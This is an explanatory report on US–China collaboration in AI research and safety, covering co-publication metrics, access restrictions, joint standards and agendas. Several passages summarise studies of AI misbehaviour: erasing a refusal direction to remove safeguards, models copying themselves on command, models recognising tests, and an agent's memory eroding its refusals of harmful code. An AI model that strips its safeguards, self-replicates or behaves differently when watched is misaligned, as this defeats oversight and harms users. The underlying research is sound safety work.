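*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a 2024 paper by Andy Arditi and colleagues, depended on access to model weights that companies had released. The study covered 13 open-weight chat models, including Qwen and Yi from China and Llama and Google's Gemma from the United States. For each model, the researchers recorded the internal activity that harmful and harmless requests produced, and used the average difference between the two to find a direction in the model's internal space. When they erased that direction, the models largely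 stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones. Access to the weights let the researchers find this weakness in both the Chinese and American models without arranging a visit.

Chinese researchers test American models in the same way. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), a team at Fudan University in Shanghai gave Llama and Qwen models the tools to operate a computer and told them to copy themselves. The Llama model succeeded in 50% of trials and the Qwen model in 90%. The title overstates the result, since the models were following instructions on a machine where their own weights were already available. Escaping from a company's guarded servers would require much more. Still, the team could test Llama for a dangerous ability without asking permission from Meta, its American developer.

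Outsiders can also change a model. Perplexity, an American search company, retrained R1 in 2025 to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors, and published the new version. Someone else could use similar methods to remove a model's refusal to help with weapons.

None of this gives a researcher access to three things that only the developer has.

- Unreleased models: a company's most capable model may be in use internally for months before release, if it is released at all. Even Microsoft's own researchers in Beijing could not join the teams with early access to GPT-4, so an outside laboratory in China would have had little chance.
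- Training records: the weights are the end product of training. They do not come with a list of the data, the earlier versions or the problems that engineers noticed and tried to fix. If a model behaves deceptively in a test, a researcher without those records will find it hard to say when the behaviour started.
- Incident reports: a company that runs a model on its own servers can see some of the attempts to misuse it. Outsiders learn about them only if the company tells them. For copies of an open-weight model running on other people's computers, the developer may not know either.

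Fixing a fault in a model may also require contact between the researcher who finds it and the company that made the model. A researcher in Berkeley who finds a way around Qwen's safeguards can publish it, but that alerts people who want to exploit it as well as Alibaba. Telling Alibaba privately first would be safer, but the researcher would need to know whom to write to and have some confidence that the company would act. Even then, a corrected release would not fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

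Chinese and American researchers do not have equal access to each other's models. The leading Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their best models, so American researchers can study the internal workings of those models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private. Researchers in China can study these models only through the companies' online services, and the companies restrict access from China.

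### Companies' own rules on access from China

Anthropic's rule is the most explicit. Its terms already excluded users in China, but Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025) extended the ban to Chinese-controlled companies wherever they operate. Its stated reason was that such companies "face legal requirements that can compel them to share data" or cooperate with intelligence services. Anthropic also said that these companies could use its models to develop applications for adversarial militaries, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* reports.

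The ban covers any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, according to The Decoder. A Singapore company that is 60% owned by a Beijing firm, for example, loses access. The Decoder expects the rule to affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. It would apparently apply to a safety team at Alibaba's Singapore office as much as to a sales team. It would not apply to a Chinese citizen at an American university, because it concerns who owns the employer.

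Anthropic's rule was new because it covered Chinese-owned companies in other countries. American AI companies had already limited sales to China, although Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) describes the rule as the first such limit. Anthropic's own earlier terms had restricted sales there, and OpenAI's products were already unavailable in China, as Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes. In June 2024, OpenAI also told developers in China that it would start blocking their connections to its models the following month.

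OpenAI will not serve Chinese companies itself, but some can use its models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Microsoft was still offering this access to business customers in China. The arrangement is commercial, so a university laboratory that wants to run thousands of hostile prompts may not qualify as a customer or be able to afford it. Analysts doubt the business will last, because Chinese models such as Kimi are cheaper and increasingly competitive.

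Anthropic's policy might reduce the risks the company describes, but it also hinders safety research. Chinese researchers who cannot lawfully use Claude cannot easily check Anthropic's claims about it or test it themselves. Anthropic could reduce this problem by giving selected researchers supervised access, though it would then have to decide whom in China to trust.

### Safety practice or capability research?

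These ties have mainly produced capability research, which makes AI systems better at their tasks. Microsoft originally planned to work on speech, vision and language in Beijing. Residual networks made image recognition more accurate, Baidu's laboratory worked on speech, and Amazon's made it easier to train a kind of neural network. The focus on capabilities is partly because most of the laboratories opened before AI safety was a large field or companies employed many people to work on it.

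Some of the work also created ethical problems. The Dispatch's *Microsoft, China, and the Future of Artificial Intelligence* discusses reports that Megvii, a Chinese facial-recognition company, used a database of faces that Microsoft had compiled. It also discusses papers that Microsoft researchers wrote with people at a Chinese military university. Microsoft's current limits on facial recognition and on work with military-linked universities would address both complaints, though the company may have adopted them as much for security as for ethical reasons.

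Microsoft Research Asia's work on recommendation systems is the best evidence of a transfer of ethics or safety practice. Microsoft says this work led to research on privacy, fairness and transparency and helped inform the company's wider approach to responsible AI. If so, ideas from Beijing influenced an American company's practice. But this is the company's own account, and it does not name a product or rule that changed.

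Published models can also spread safety practices between the two countries. An American start-up that builds on Moonshot AI's Kimi inherits whatever refusals Moonshot trained into it, along with any political censorship, and may leave both in place. This is probably the most common way one country's safety decisions now reach users in the other, but it is unreliable, because the start-up can train the refusals away and may not know why Moonshot put them there.

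The laboratories may have helped joint safety work most through people who later left them. Zhang worked with American colleagues for years as head of Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, long before he helped convene IDAIS. Working for a company from the other country does not always lead to closer ties, however. Amodei spent about a year at a Chinese company, and the company he now leads has the most explicit rule against serving Chinese-owned firms.

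## How much do researchers in the two countries publish together?

American and Chinese researchers wrote 9,660 AI papers together in 2021, about five times as many as in 2010, according to Stanford HAI. The next-highest total for any pair of countries was 3,560, by the United States and Britain. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) describes data up to 2024 in which China is also the strongest AI research partner of Britain and the European Union.

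AI research as a whole has grown very fast, so a rising number of joint papers does not necessarily mean that Chinese and American researchers are working more closely together.

### Three ways to measure joint publication

The simplest measure is the number of US–China papers. It shows how much joint work exists, but it tends to rise whenever the two countries publish more. Dividing the number by all AI papers worldwide gives joint work's share of the field. That share depends partly on other countries, so a surge of papers from India would lower it even if nothing changed between Americans and Chinese. A size-adjusted index avoids this problem by comparing joint papers only with the two countries' own output:

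index = US–China papers ÷ √(US papers × Chinese papers)

*US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, an analysis by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), uses an index based on the geometric mean because one country may publish far more than the other. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, and a single very large number distorts it less than it distorts the ordinary average.

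An example with invented figures shows how the measures can move in different directions:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| US papers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chinese papers | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| All papers worldwide | 40,000 | 75,000 |
| US–China papers | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| US–China share of all papers | 2.5% | 2% |
| Size-adjusted index | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Share of US papers with a co-author in China | 10% | 15% |
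| Share of Chinese papers with a co-author in the US | 10% | 3.75% |

Joint papers rise by half, but their share of the field and the index both fall because Chinese output quadruples. American researchers would see a larger share of their colleagues writing with partners in China, while Chinese researchers would see a much smaller share of theirs working with Americans.

Studies also count joint papers differently. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, counts a paper once for every pair of countries among its authors' institutions. Its *Cross-Border Tech Research Metrics* gives the example of a paper by authors from New York University, Oxford and Peking University, which counts for the US–UK, US–China and China–UK pairs. A paper with 20 authors in Beijing and one in Boston therefore counts as much as one with authors split evenly between the two countries.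 ASPI gives a paper less weight if it also has authors from third countries. The two organisations' totals are therefore not comparable, although their trends may be.

### The count at NeurIPS

WIRED, an American technology magazine, found 134 joint US–China papers among the 4,497 at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, and 141 among the 5,290 in 2025. Joint papers rose by 5% while the total rose by 18%, so their share fell from about 2.98% to 2.67%.

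NeurIPS 2025 would have needed about 158 joint papers to match the 2024 share, 17 more than WIRED found. That gap is too small to show that joint work declined. WIRED used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to help search thousands of papers, and an automated search can easily miss an affiliation or assign it to the wrong country. Even a perfect count would vary by a dozen or so papers from year to year by chance. WIRED's figures are better evidence that joint work at the conference held roughly steady.

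The size-adjusted index probably fell, though WIRED's figures are not enough to calculate it. Chinese institutions overtook American ones in the number of NeurIPS papers in 2025, according to an analysis cited in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). If the two countries' combined output grew even roughly as fast as the conference, a 5% rise in joint papers would not have kept up with it.

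A share below 3% is small for two countries that together supply most of the conference's authors. If two authors were picked at random from The Economist's 2025 sample, the chance that one worked in China and the other in the United States would be nearly a quarter. But most researchers write with people in their own laboratory, so the share would be lower than under random pairing even between friendly countries.

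WIRED also found that Meta's Llama was important to 106 papers with authors at Chinese institutions, and that Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 63 papers with authors at American institutions. Some of these may be joint papers, but both models are open-weight, so researchers can use them without a collaborator in the other country.

### Growth and slowdown since 2000

Two years of one conference say little about the longer trend. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 for the journal *Science and Public Policy*, and divided the period into four phases:

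- 2000–2009: Western countries led a research network with a single centre.
- 2010–2016: China rose, and the network developed a second centre.
- 2017–2021: collaboration peaked, although political relations were already under strain.
- 2022–2025: the network began to split along strategic lines.

They also found that China publishes the most papers, while the United States keeps more influence over the structure of the network. The dates of the phases are partly a matter of judgement, because collaboration changes gradually. Figures for the most recent years also need some caution, because databases take time to record new papers, which can make a recent fall look larger than it is.

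Other counts also show growth slowing towards the end of the third phase. The Emerging Technology Observatory found that US–China AI papers rose by only about 3% from 2020 to 2021. Stanford's 2023 AI Index put the rise at 2.1%, the smallest since 2010. Joint papers in all fields fell by 5% in the same year, according to a Japanese government study that the Observatory discusses.

The absolute numbers are less certain than the trend. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) reports more than 46,000 joint AI papers over the previous decade, using the Observatory's data. That is an average of about 4,600 a year, less than half Stanford HAI's figure for 2021. Growth over the decade explains some of the difference, but the two sources probably also use different definitions of an AI paper.

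ASPI found a clearer decline in a much wider field. It searched more than seven million papers on 74 technologies it considers critical, and US–China collaboration peaked in 2019. The volume of joint work has since fallen, and the size-adjusted index has fallen more steeply, back towards its 2005 level. In 2016 nearly half of China's international collaborations involved American scientists, and the latest figure is slightly more than a quarter. The United States is still China's largest partner. Part of the drop in its share reflects new Chinese partnerships with countries such as Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, which could reduce the American share even if no American project ended.

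### Differences between subfields

The trend varies across AI subfields. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and mid-2024, in five subfields: general AI, computer vision, machine learning, language processing, and web and information retrieval, which includes search engines.

US–China links made up about 12.4% of all international collaboration at these conferences in 2020–2024, the largest share of any pair of countries. The figure was about 15% in web and information retrieval but only about 8% in machine learning, lower than the figures for Britain and Germany.

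The 8% is compatible with WIRED's figure of less than 3%, even though NeurIPS is one of the three machine-learning conferences in the study. WIRED divided joint papers by all papers, while Li and colleagues divided US–China links only by international links. If a quarter of a conference's papers were international and 8% of those were US–China collaborations, those collaborations would make up 2% of all its papers.

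Li and colleagues measured international collaboration in two ways. The proportion of papers with authors in more than one country rose in most subfields, reaching 40% in computer vision and 38% in web and information retrieval in 2020–2024. But when they counted every possible pair of co-authors on each paper, the proportion of pairs working in different countries peaked in most subfields in 2010–2014 and has since fallen. They suggest that the main reason for the decline may be less academic exchange between China and the United States.

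Larger teams would produce a similar fall in the share of co-author pairs that cross a border, even without any change in politics. When one member works abroad, two of the three pairs in a three-person team cross a border (67%), compared with four of the ten pairs in a five-person team (40%). Papers in the general AI subfield averaged 2.5 authors in 2000–2004 and 4.5 in 2020–2024. Some of the fall therefore probably comes from adding domestic colleagues to teams that still have a foreign member.

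Machine learning is the exception, since both measures fell there. Only about 5% of its author pairs spanned two countries in 2020–2024, a far smaller share than in the other subfields. Li and colleagues again suspect that worsening relations between the two countries are the cause, but gaps in the data could also be responsible. They took affiliations from OpenAlex, the open catalogue that seems to have mixed up some DeepSeek authors with other people. Their list of highly cited papers gives no institution for the first author of the paper on PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning program. If many other machine-learning papers lack affiliations, the counts would leave out some of their international teams.

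### How the findings fit together

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the years each study compares. A comparison of 2010 with 2021 shows rapid growth because it ends at or near the peak. ASPI's comparison of 2019 with 2024 shows decline. Both conferences in WIRED's analysis took place after the peak, so the analysis cannot show whether joint work was more common before it.

The timing of the peak also depends on the field. Joint AI papers by American and Chinese researchers were still increasing in 2021, when joint papers across all fields were falling. ASPI's 2019 peak is for a group of technologies that includes AI but also areas such as nanomaterials, so AI may have peaked in a different year. Zhang and colleagues' phases suggest that joint AI papers peaked somewhat later, around 2021.

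Most of the remaining difference comes from the denominator. In ASPI's data, China's share of global output rose from 13% in 2005 to nearly 40%. Growth that large lowers the index unless joint papers also grow very quickly, and Chinese researchers now have many more potential partners at home. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because ASPI found that the volume of joint work also fell. ASPI links that fall to American security policies, which began at about the same time.

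The studies suggest that American and Chinese researchers still publish thousands of AI papers together each year, but that joint work has become less common relative to the two countries' output. The evidence for this relative decline is stronger for technology research in general than for AI alone. A yearly index for AI papers up to 2025, calculated with one database and one definition of AI, would resolve much of the uncertainty.

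### Joint papers on AI safety

Bucknall and colleagues provide the best-known figure for safety research. They used the Observatory's Country Activity Tracker, an online tool that compares countries' research output, to chart the foreign co-authors of American safety researchers. China passed Britain as the largest foreign partner in 2017 and kept that position through 2022. Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete.

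In the same data, a large majority of American safety papers had no foreign co-author. China can therefore be the largest foreign partner and still take part in only a small share of American safety research. The chart counts a paper with both British and Chinese co-authors once for each country, so the countries' percentages overlap.

Safety research grew especially fast in 2023, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*. The first IDAIS meeting took place that October, and governments began to set up AI safety institutes soon afterwards. The chart ends before any of this could have led to joint papers, so the collaboration it shows mostly grew out of ordinary academic contact.

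#### What counts as a safety paper

CSET, the Georgetown centre behind the Observatory, uses computer classifiers to select the papers counted in these figures. Some find English-language papers on AI, computer vision, robotics or language processing, and another predicts which of those are about safety. CSET trained the safety classifier on a broad definition, meant to cover anything commonly linked to the safety or security of AI, and warns that it sometimes includes papers it should not.

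The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* lists some of the main topics that the label "AI safety" covers. They include data poisoning (tampering with the examples a model learns from), out-of-distribution detection (recognising inputs unlike those a model was trained on), algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning. A paper by researchers at Stanford and Tsinghua on gender bias in image captions could therefore count as joint safety work.

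The figure in Bucknall and colleagues combines collaboration on AI safety and AI ethics, so it cannot show how many joint papers deal with deception by models or loss of human control. These could be a small part of the total. The figure also leaves out papers published only in Chinese and research that companies keep private. Leaving out the Chinese-language papers probably has little effect on the count of joint papers, which American and Chinese authors usually write in English, but it makes Chinese safety research look smaller than it is.

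#### Newer figures

The Emerging Technology Observatory has since published *AI safety*, which lists 11,829 safety papers from 2019–2024 with an author at an American institution and 6,772 with an author at a Chinese one. Over those years, American output grew by 66% and Chinese output by 365%. Tsinghua's 588 papers are second only to Carnegie Mellon's 646, and it ranks first among all institutions in highly cited papers.

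These totals do not show how many papers the two countries wrote together, but they do show that the number of joint papers in 2024 would have to be about 2.8 times the number in 2019 for the size-adjusted index to stay level. If joint papers had grown only as fast as American ones, the index would have fallen by about 40%. A doubling of US–China safety papers since 2019 would therefore still be a relative decline.

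Safety papers are about 2% of all AI papers, according to the Observatory. If they were also 2% of the 9,660 joint papers that Stanford HAI counted in 2021, there would have been around 190 joint safety papers that year. This is a very rough estimate, and the true number may be lower because Chinese institutions are less active in safety than in most other parts of AI research.

Combining different editions of the Observatory's data into a trend would be a mistake. For 2018–2023, the Observatory attributed 30% of about 45,000 safety papers to American institutions, or some 13,500 papers. For 2019–2024, the American share is 21% and the total is lower, even though American output was growing. A change in the underlying data or the classifier more likely explains this than a sudden drop in American safety research. The Chinese share is 12% in both editions.

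The Observatory's dataset of cross-border papers has a separate category for AI safety and marks years with incomplete data. It omits any year in which two countries have fewer than 25 joint papers, because errors in matching authors to countries could distort such small numbers. That rule is sensible for comparing countries, but it would make the dataset a poor tool for studying a narrow topic such as deception by models, on which two countries might rarely publish 25 joint papers in a year. A researcher studying such a topic would probably have to find the joint papers and read them.

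### Do joint papers have more impact?

AlShebli and colleagues examined records of more than 350,000 AI scientists and five million papers, and found that joint papers between China and the United States were still relatively rare. When they compared joint papers with similar papers that were not joint, each country's work had more impact when it involved the other.

The result may partly reflect who takes part in joint work. Strong teams are more likely to have contacts abroad, money for travel and a reputation that attracts partners, and their papers would be well cited anyway. The Observatory's safety figures show how large this effect could be. Safety papers from Carnegie Mellon average 90 citations, against 48 for all American safety papers, and those from Tsinghua average 57, against 36 for all Chinese ones. If such universities produced most of the joint papers, joint work would look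 more influential than the national averages even if the partnership had added nothing.

Matching reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because a study can match papers only on recorded characteristics, such as year of publication, and not on how promising an idea seemed at the start. A professor in Berkeley may save her best project for a partner in Beijing whom she trusts, or may contact him only because the project is too ambitious for her own group. Either way, the joint paper had better prospects before the collaboration began.

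Citations also measure how widely a paper is known. A joint paper has authors who can present it to colleagues in both countries, and those colleagues may cite it because they have heard of it. Reaching more researchers is a benefit, but AlShebli and colleagues' finding does not separate it from the benefit of a better method or a more reliable result.

Comparing papers by the same people, with and without a partner in the other country, would be a stronger test because it would account for lasting differences in ability. It would still not account for researchers saving their best ideas for joint work. If a change in visa or funding rules ended some collaborations regardless of how well they were going, it could help to compare the later work of the people affected with that of similar colleagues who kept their partners.

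Citations are a poor measure of the value of joint safety research, even if working together reliably affects them. Safety papers averaged 28 citations in the Observatory's figures for 2018–2023, compared with 16 for other AI papers, but a joint test that exposes a dangerous fault can be useful without attracting many citations.

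## What joint work on AI ethics and safety has been done?

Joint Chinese-American work on AI ethics and safety includes technical standards, research agendas, risk assessments and experiments. Some of the best-known documents in the field had contributors from only one of the two countries, or came mainly from a third. For others, people from both countries agreed on a text but left the recommended research to separate teams.

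### Ethics principles and the Partnership on AI

BAAI published the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019 with Peking University, Tsinghua, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Yi Zeng, a professor at the Academy, helped lead the drafting. The 15 principles cover the development, use and governance of AI. Under them, developers should respect privacy and human dignity, reduce bias and make systems easier to explain and audit. One principle calls for continuing research on the risks of superintelligence, and another for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race".

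Most of this would have been familiar to Western readers. Three days earlier, the United States and the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, had adopted AI principles that also cover fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center later compared 36 sets of principles, including the Beijing ones, and found eight recurring themes. The texts overlap partly because they are so general. For example, two governments can both endorse privacy while giving their police very different access to personal data.

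No American institution helped issue the Beijing AI Principles, so their resemblance to Western texts does not count as collaboration or coordination. The Chinese and American governments did coordinate in June 2019, when both endorsed the G20's AI principles, which drew on the OECD's.

Baidu's membership of the Partnership on AI was a more direct tie. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership in 2016 to develop good practice in AI, and Baidu became its first Chinese member in October 2018. Baidu had left by June 2020, reportedly because of the cost of membership. US-China relations were deteriorating at the time, which may have made the fee harder to justify. Baidu's membership led to no prominent joint study or standard.

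*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020) examines why such efforts are difficult. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two colleagues at Cambridge wrote it with Zeng and Zhe Liu in Beijing. They argue that mistrust between cultures comes more from misunderstanding, and less from real disagreement about values, than people often suppose. One misunderstanding they cite is the Western belief that China's social credit system gives every citizen a single score. They add that people can agree on a practice for different reasons. They recommend translating more documents, exchanging students and holding conferences on different continents.

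The paper supports its claim about misunderstanding with examples rather than measurements. Some disagreements would remain even with better translation, such as whether a safety test should penalise a model for criticising the government. The paper is also a British–Chinese collaboration, with no author at an American institution. That collaboration has continued, with Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh heading the list of contributors to a later World Internet Conference report on AI safety.

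### Security standards for language models

Chinese and American companies have worked on standards through the World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards* says WDTA was established in 2023 under a United Nations framework. WDTA's honorary chairman also chairs the UN's commission on science and technology for development. Despite these UN ties, WDTA's standards are voluntary.

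WDTA released its first two AI standards in April 2024 at a side event of a UN conference in Geneva. They divided the work in different ways:

- Huang and Frase (2024), in *Generative AI Application Security Testing and Validation Standard*, set out how to test applications built on language models. Researchers from Nvidia, Meta and other organisations wrote the standard, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Ant, Baidu and Tencent were among the reviewers, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s Ant, Baidu, Tencent collaborate with US firms OpenAI, Nvidia*.
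- Wang and Peng (2024), in *Large Language Model Security Testing Method*, deal with the models themselves. Weiqiang Wang, the first lead author, worked at Ant, the Chinese payments company. The method tests how well a model withstands adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make it misbehave. It grades attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model, from random attempts to attacks with full access to its inner workings.

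The working group behind both standards had co-chairs from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Greater China branch of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Both documents misspell Anthropic's name in the acknowledgements, which suggests the company did not check the final text closely.

A third standard followed in September 2024 at a conference in Shanghai. It covers a language model's supply chain, which is the data, software and services that a developer gets from others. For example, if a bank runs a chatbot that one company built on another company's model, a fault at either company could expose the bank's customers. Ant, Tencent and Baidu worked on the standard with Microsoft, Google and Meta. *New AI supply chain standard brings together Ant, Tencent, Baidu*, by Chen and Feng, lists data leaks, model tampering and suppliers' failure to comply with rules among the risks the standard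 addresses.

These standards are collaborations because people from both countries worked on the same texts. It is less clear how much each company contributed, since a reviewer may have rewritten a chapter or simply approved it.

There is little evidence that anyone uses the standards. The trade website TechIntelPro reported pilot certifications in finance and healthcare when WDTA released a fourth standard, on testing AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help). The report is a weak source, and a pilot could involve very few products. The evidence would be stronger if a regulator required the tests or a developer published its results.

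Ant itself could not now try its method on Claude without breaking Anthropic's rule against Chinese-controlled users.

### A joint warning in *Science*

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in its final version in May 2024, has 25 authors. Four were at Chinese institutions: Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan at Tsinghua, and Qiqi Gao at a law university in Shanghai. Eight had an American affiliation, five of them at Berkeley. The first two authors worked in Canada and the last two at Oxford.

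The authors reported no new experiment. They argued that companies were building autonomous AI systems much faster than anyone was learning to control them, and cited estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety. Their main proposals were:

- Research budgets: large technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.
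- Safety cases: developers of the most capable models should have to show that their plans keep risks acceptable, as aircraft makers do. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system will not cross set limits.
- Automatic rules: strict requirements should take effect when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows, so that governments need not agree on a forecast first.
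- Outside audits: regulators should require developers to give auditors extensive access to a model from the start of development.

The authors collaborated only on writing the paper. Otherwise they coordinated, agreeing on what governments and companies should do without planning to do any of it together. A small group of senior scientists, including the four conveners of IDAIS, connected the authors. The paper first appeared online the same month as the first IDAIS meeting.

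Some of the paper's proposals have since become more common. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models, and California passed a law with protections for whistleblowers and rules on reporting incidents. But Anthropic had published its first such framework before the paper appeared, and many other people were asking for the same laws, so it is hard to credit the paper with either change. The spending target seems to have had little effect. In 2026, an overlapping group of scientists wrote that investment in AI capabilities still outpaced safety efforts.

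### The Singapore Consensus

The next shared agenda, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), was narrower and more technical. It sets out the results of a conference that the Singapore government hosted in April 2025, where more than 100 participants discussed what safety researchers should work on. Six of the eight planning committee members had also co-written the *Science* paper.

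The committee prepared a draft from the first International AI Safety Report and earlier research agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NIST. Participants then commented in writing and in person over several rounds. The committee looked for broad agreement, which tends to leave out ideas that divide researchers, even promising ones. Contributors took part as individuals, so an OpenAI employee's name on the list does not commit OpenAI to anything.

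The 2025 document divides technical safety research into three areas:

- Risk assessment: finding out how likely and how severe a harm is. This includes tests for dangerous abilities, more precise measurement, and secure facilities where outside auditors can examine a model without being able to steal it.
- Development: building systems that are trustworthy in the first place. Developers have to specify how a system should behave, design it to behave that way and verify that it does.
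- Control: monitoring a system after release and intervening when it goes wrong. The area also covers tracking AI across society and preparing institutions for its effects.

The boundaries are not strict. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons could belong to development or control, depending on whether it counts as part of the system.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) updated the agenda after a second conference in May 2026. Chinese organisations had a much larger part in this edition.

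| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries represented | 11 | 13 |
| Planning or steering committee | 8 members | 14 members |
| Members at American organisations | 3 | 4 |
| Members at Chinese organisations | 2 | 5 |
| Chinese organisations in the writing team | None | Concordia AI, with one of the three lead writers |
| Large Chinese technology companies among the contributors | None | Alibaba, Ant, ByteDance and Huawei |
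| Research areas | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three and societal resilience |

The most important change in 2026 was that researchers from large Chinese developers contributed, which none had done in 2025. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft contributed in both years. Staff of the Partnership on AI also contributed in 2026, so the organisation was again working alongside Chinese companies, although Baidu was not one of them.

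Chinese companies also have practical knowledge of one of the new priorities, safeguards that still work after someone retrains a published model. Bengio and colleagues want research on these safeguards, and they estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Alibaba publishes open-weight models, so its engineers can find out which safeguards are practical.

The 2026 edition has a companion report on AI agents, which draws on developers' own practices and sets out ten principles, including least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs for its task). It also describes relevant rules in China, the United States, Singapore and the European Union. This makes it more useful to a company than a list of research topics, though the report notes that some of the practices are much better established than others.

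Both editions are collaborations on a text that calls for coordinated research. Agreement on priorities may also improve safety less than hoped, since many recent incidents could have been prevented with existing methods, according to Bengio and colleagues. In those cases, developers had too little incentive to use them.

A few contributors have raised their concerns with politicians. Xue Lan and Max Tegmark, who both helped plan the two Singapore conferences, spoke at a public meeting on AI risk that Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill in April 2026, according to I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). More often, such work has no channel to government. China Focus points out that there is no process for bringing the definitions in the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary into NIST's standards work, and recommends giving Track 2 participants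 designated contacts at NIST and its Chinese counterpart, TC260.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain commissioned a regular scientific assessment of AI risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition, produced with support from the British government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Montreal. It reviews existing research and makes no policy recommendations.

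About ten of the more than 30 writers worked at American institutions, including Stanford, Harvard and Berkeley, while only one, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, worked at a Chinese organisation. Yao and Zhang reviewed the draft as senior advisers, as did Russell and several other Americans. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no Chinese companies. The writers may therefore have known less about how Chinese developers manage risk than about how American developers do.

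The *International AI Safety Report* has an advisory panel of people nominated by governments and international organisations. In July 2025, the British government's list of panel members named Yi Zeng for China and Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce, for the United States. When the 2026 edition appeared in February, the panel still included China but no longer included the United States. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, confirmed that the American government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version.

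The report is therefore a real collaboration, but mainly among American, British, Canadian and European researchers, with a few Chinese participants. It is most clearly useful to Chinese-American relations because experts from both countries reviewed the same account of the evidence. For example, Bengio and colleagues conclude that testing a model before release has become harder because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. American and Chinese officials could use that finding in a discussion without first agreeing on whose researchers to believe.

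The new edition covers less ethics than the first, the 2025 report, which also included bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. It concentrates on risks that emerge in the most capable systems and leaves many of the broader concerns to other assessments, including those of a United Nations scientific panel.

### Joint experiments

Chinese and American researchers often study the same problem separately. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, for example, cites two groups that studied whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, found that Claude 4.6 frequently remarked that it was being tested, and concluded that the test results were not reliable evidence of the model's alignment. A team at Fudan University investigated the same effect independently. Readers can compare such results, but the researchers did not have to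 share methods or data.

Three technical papers from 2025 go further, because people in both countries worked on the same study.

*Value Compass Benchmarks* is the closest of the three to ethics. It came from the project of the same name at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing and presents a public platform for comparing the values that language models express. Many earlier tests used a fixed set of questions, which a model may have seen in training, and reduced the answers to a single score. The Value Compass team generated new questions as models improved and scored the answers on 27 dimensions, some taken from established psychological theories of human values. The platform covers 33 leading models and compares their values with those of different cultures. The scores depend on software that identifies which values an answer expresses, so a bias in that software would affect every model's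 results.

An American company's laboratory in China led directly to this joint paper on ethics. The paper's American co-authors include James Evans of the University of Chicago, who was already one of the laboratory's research collaborators, and Jindong Wang of William & Mary, a university in Virginia, who used to work there.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* examines four ways an agent can change itself as it works: retraining its model, storing memories of past tasks, creating tools and rearranging its workflow. Most of the authors were at Shanghai AI Laboratory and other Chinese institutions, and one, Boyi Wei, was at Princeton. In one experiment, a coding agent built on a Qwen model kept records of earlier tasks and consulted them for new ones. It refused more than 99% of requests for harmful code before it had these records and about 54% afterwards. The share of requests that produced working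 harmful code rose from under 1% to about 21%.

The result matters because nobody had attacked the agent or trained it to be harmful. A developer who tested the agent only before release would have missed the problem. But the figures come from one agent and one set of requests, so they do not show how far other agents would deteriorate. The researchers found related problems in agents built on other leading models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

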